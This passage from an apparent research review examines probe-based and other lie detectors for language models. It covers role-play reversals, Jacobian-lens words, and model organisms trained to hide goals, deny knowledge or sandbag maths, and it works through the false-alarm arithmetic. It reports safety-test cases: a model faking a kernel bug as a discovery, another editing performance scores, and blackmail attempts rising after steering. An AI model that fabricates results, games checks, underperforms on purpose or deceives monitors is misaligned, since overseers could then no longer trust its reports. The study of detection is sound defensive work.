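If we compare the layers' readings with the model's own answer, the hard question shows the same pattern as the lie, even though the late layer is right about the hard question. An alarm can't distinguish between cases that trigger it equally often. If role-played answers are 20 times as common as lies and trigger the alarm at the same rate, it will flag 20 role-played answers for every lie.

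Comparing the two probes also misses some lies, because the late probe can keep tracking the truth, as it mostly did in two of Jayabahu's models. Comparing either probe with the model's answer would catch those lies.

When a model sincerely believes something false, its layers agree just as they do on a correct answer it knows well, because no layer represents the truth and so none can contradict the answer. The same problem arises with beliefs about conduct. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that models trained to regard their conduct as right can lack the internal conflict that deception probes rely on.

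Even the first row of the table covers different things. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare it with simpler deception in animals. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical. The equivalent test for a model is to vary the prompt and check whether the false answer depends on what the listener believes.

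Smith and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably giving a learned response. The quirky models also respond to a name, so the disagreement between their layers may be a sign of the same kind of response and might not appear in a model that plans to deceive.

### When a role changes the representation

The "sometimes" in the table comes from a Google DeepMind study. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe on the activations at "Yes" or "No". They then added up, over all questions,

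margin = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer.

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a few reversed answers as examples, was enough to make the margin negative. The researchers added opposite-day prompts, labelled according to the real facts, to the probe's training data so that such prompts would not reverse it.

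The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one script, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe then ranked answers about chakras backwards but still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly. The model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect on the probe, though the right answers there are more disputable.

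The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as factuality could be read reliably, and persisted through the later layers. Probes at a middle and a late layer would therefore both have classified the role's answers as true, so an alarm triggered by disagreement between them would not have gone off.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model came to believe in chakras. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a sign of role-play. An openly labelled science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the margin. But the user asked the test questions after the story had ended, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model answers while playing an openly fictional role.

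Role-play training by Sturgeon and colleagues barely changed Llama's truth scores, but they tested their probes on claims in the user's turn, whereas the Gemma probes were tested on answers in the model's own turn. Model size may also matter, since the reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

### "Fictional" and "fake" in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens might help tell these cases apart by showing how the model classifies its situation. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked among the lens's top ten words. They did not when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, or in the base model it was trained from. If "fictional" appeared alongside a disagreement between layers, that would suggest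 role-play rather than a lie.

Other readings came from safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert a made-up one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, then "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

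The same words also appear when the model isn't deceiving anyone. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, and "fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read invented search results that it took for a prompt injection. "Fake" can refer to the model's own act, to the test it is in or to someone else's text, and a monitor searching for the word would flag all three.

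In the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" did reflect something that influenced the model. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

These audit readings are case studies without error rates. Nobody has counted how often "fake" appears during ordinary honest work, or how often a model fabricates something without such a word appearing. The closest thing to a count is a test on 40 coding prompts, in which words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared often in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hardly ever in a comparison model. Because the test compared two models, it doesn't show whether these words can separate one model's lies from its honest answers. Gurnee and colleagues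 also warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the representations the lens reads.

### Liars with verified beliefs

Measuring error rates requires reliably labelled lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to represent the sky as green, or may have learned the words as a reflex.

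They built 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's replies and had a second model make small corrections. They then trained the model on the corrected replies with the system prompt removed. One kind of organism assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

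Cooney and colleagues first checked belief by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. They kept a lie only if this reasoning clearly showed the belief that the reply denied. But the training data had included such reasoning, so the model might only have been reproducing it. They then added new tasks where the belief matters without being mentioned. For example, a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery" shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The gender organisms acted on the intended gender in 60% of such tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

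Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is partly circular. Proving that a model represents the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the organisms include only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting.

Prompted lies were fairly easy to detect. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). Lies that models had been trained to tell were much harder to detect. The table compares median results for the models trained to lie with those for prompted lies by the same base models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

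| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations throughout the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked if it lied | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

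A detector that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for both probes, so misplaced cut-offs explain part of the collapse, but the probes' ranking also got worse. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the chain of thought.

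The two probes failed for different reasons. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to keep the gender secret, while the Apollo probe stayed near chance. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe, whereas the Apollo probe could not detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

### The same denial, true or false

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether the model's statement is false. The group then tested whether the probes could detect lies that a reader could not identify from the visible text.

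They also trained an eighth organism. If the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the organism steers users who ask about graphics chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For users on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

In the main test, two organisms denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the chains of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

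A probe could do this by recognising differences between the two organisms' weights that have nothing to do with lying. The two customer tiers control for this, because they share the same weights and their system prompts differ in one line. At one cut-off, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier ones. A second control also keeps the prompt fixed, and compares an organism's denials of its own goal with its true denials of other goals. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths one. Each control has a different gap, so together they are good evidence that the probes detect more than a quirk of one comparison.

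Several things differed from the earlier study:

| | Did-You-Lie probe | FIBS axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own honest and dishonest answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts on many subjects, mostly from other sources |
| Layers | One | Six, from 30% to 90% depth |
| Tokens | The "yes" or "no" after "did you lie?" | The last user message and the model's reply |
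| Organisms tested | Versions based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | Versions based on Qwen 3.6 |

The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. Its median AUROC was 0.94 when measured against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe's transcripts in this comparison still included the chain of thought, which may have raised its score.

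Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS to see how much the architecture mattered. The probes' medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across four layers between 55% and 90% depth. The architecture therefore accounted for about 0.09 of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The other differences together account for at most about 0.11, and the study did not separate them.

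The result does not show that disagreement between layers reveals a lie. With the chain of thought removed, averaging six linear probes gave a median AUROC of 0.90, close to the axial probe's 0.91, even though an average can't measure disagreement. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" also gave 0.91.

The axial probe also missed many lies, which these medians don't show. With a cut-off that allowed 2% false alarms, it caught a median of 40%, ranging from 5% for the maths organism to 94% for the Bird Labs one.

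The failure on maths might be another case of sincere belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not represent itself as having the hidden goal while it answers questions about that goal. Its chain of thought tends to include statements that it is trained to underperform, rather than that it underperforms. When the previous turn contained an example of the organism underperforming, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

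A less favourable explanation is that the example puts evidence of the falsehood into the transcript, which makes the case more like the probe's training data. A separate model trained to answer questions about activations reached an AUROC of 0.80 without the example, so the activations contained some information that the probe had missed. If researchers treat every missed lie as a sincere belief, no result can count against the detector.

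### Doubtful labels and reversed probes

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported similar problems with detectors that do not use probes. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned models on half of the lie types to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on models that denied being able to do one task helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

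The labels were doubtful too. The researchers first compared each model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, then had GPT-5 review the results with the full background information. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Such errors limit the score that any detector can achieve. If a fraction e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a detector that identifies every lie correctly has a measured AUROC of

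(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.90. Systematic labeling errors can instead inflate the score, because a detector trained on labels with the same errors can learn to reproduce them.

The table of layer patterns leaves out a case that appears in one of the settings. A star marked one option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that option, then justified it with plausible reasons that never mentioned the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie, but they note that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice while it writes the explanation. If so, it is inventing reasons, and there may be no true account in any layer for another layer to contradict.

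Activation probes can also fail on new kinds of lie. After a lie-detection competition in July 2026, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on its own collection of deception datasets. Every probe worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies, by a statistically significant margin. If this happens to a probe at one depth but not to a probe at another, the two will disagree about both lies and honest answers. An alarm based on their disagreement would then show only that the data are unlike the training data.

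### When lies are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies, wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are lies and 99,900 are honest. The detector flags 95 of the lies and 4,995 of the honest answers, so the share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

The detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest answers for half of its alarms to be correct. The median result for the FIBS probes on hidden goals, 40% of lies caught at 2% false alarms, would give 40 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be correct. A detector with this many false alarms can still help people decide what to examine first, because a flagged answer in the original example is about 19 times as likely to be a lie as an answer picked at random.

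Comparing paired answers can remove some false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, fill in "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and subtract the second probe score from the first. If an unusual conversation raises the score to 0.8 with either answer, the difference is 0, which avoids a false alarm. After a lie, the two scores might be 0.85 and 0.30, a difference of 0.55. But a model playing a role has also said something untrue, so this comparison can't be expected to separate role-play from lying.

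Another kind of pair comes from asking the original question again, several times, in a fresh conversation. A model that lied or played a role should give the true answer, one with no view should give varying answers, and one with a false belief should repeat its error. This separates knowledge from ignorance, but it still doesn't separate role-play from lying. It also shows only what the model represents in the fresh conversation, which may differ from what it represented in the original, as the chakra script suggests.

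A second detector that reads the conversation can identify whether the user asked for a story, a character or someone else's opinion. It can also detect lies that the text does not reveal. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it had always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three other models, used as judges, distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They probably relied on whether they could answer the question, which itself predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. This method works only when the judge and the model being tested have much the same knowledge, and it would not reveal a hidden goal.

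A second detector helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and their errors are independent. In the earlier example, requiring both to fire leaves about 90 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 27% of alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the honest answers are role-play and both detectors fire on 800 of them, that share falls to 8%. It rises to about 17% if the second detector identifies the role-play from the conversation in three-quarters of those 800 cases and clears them.
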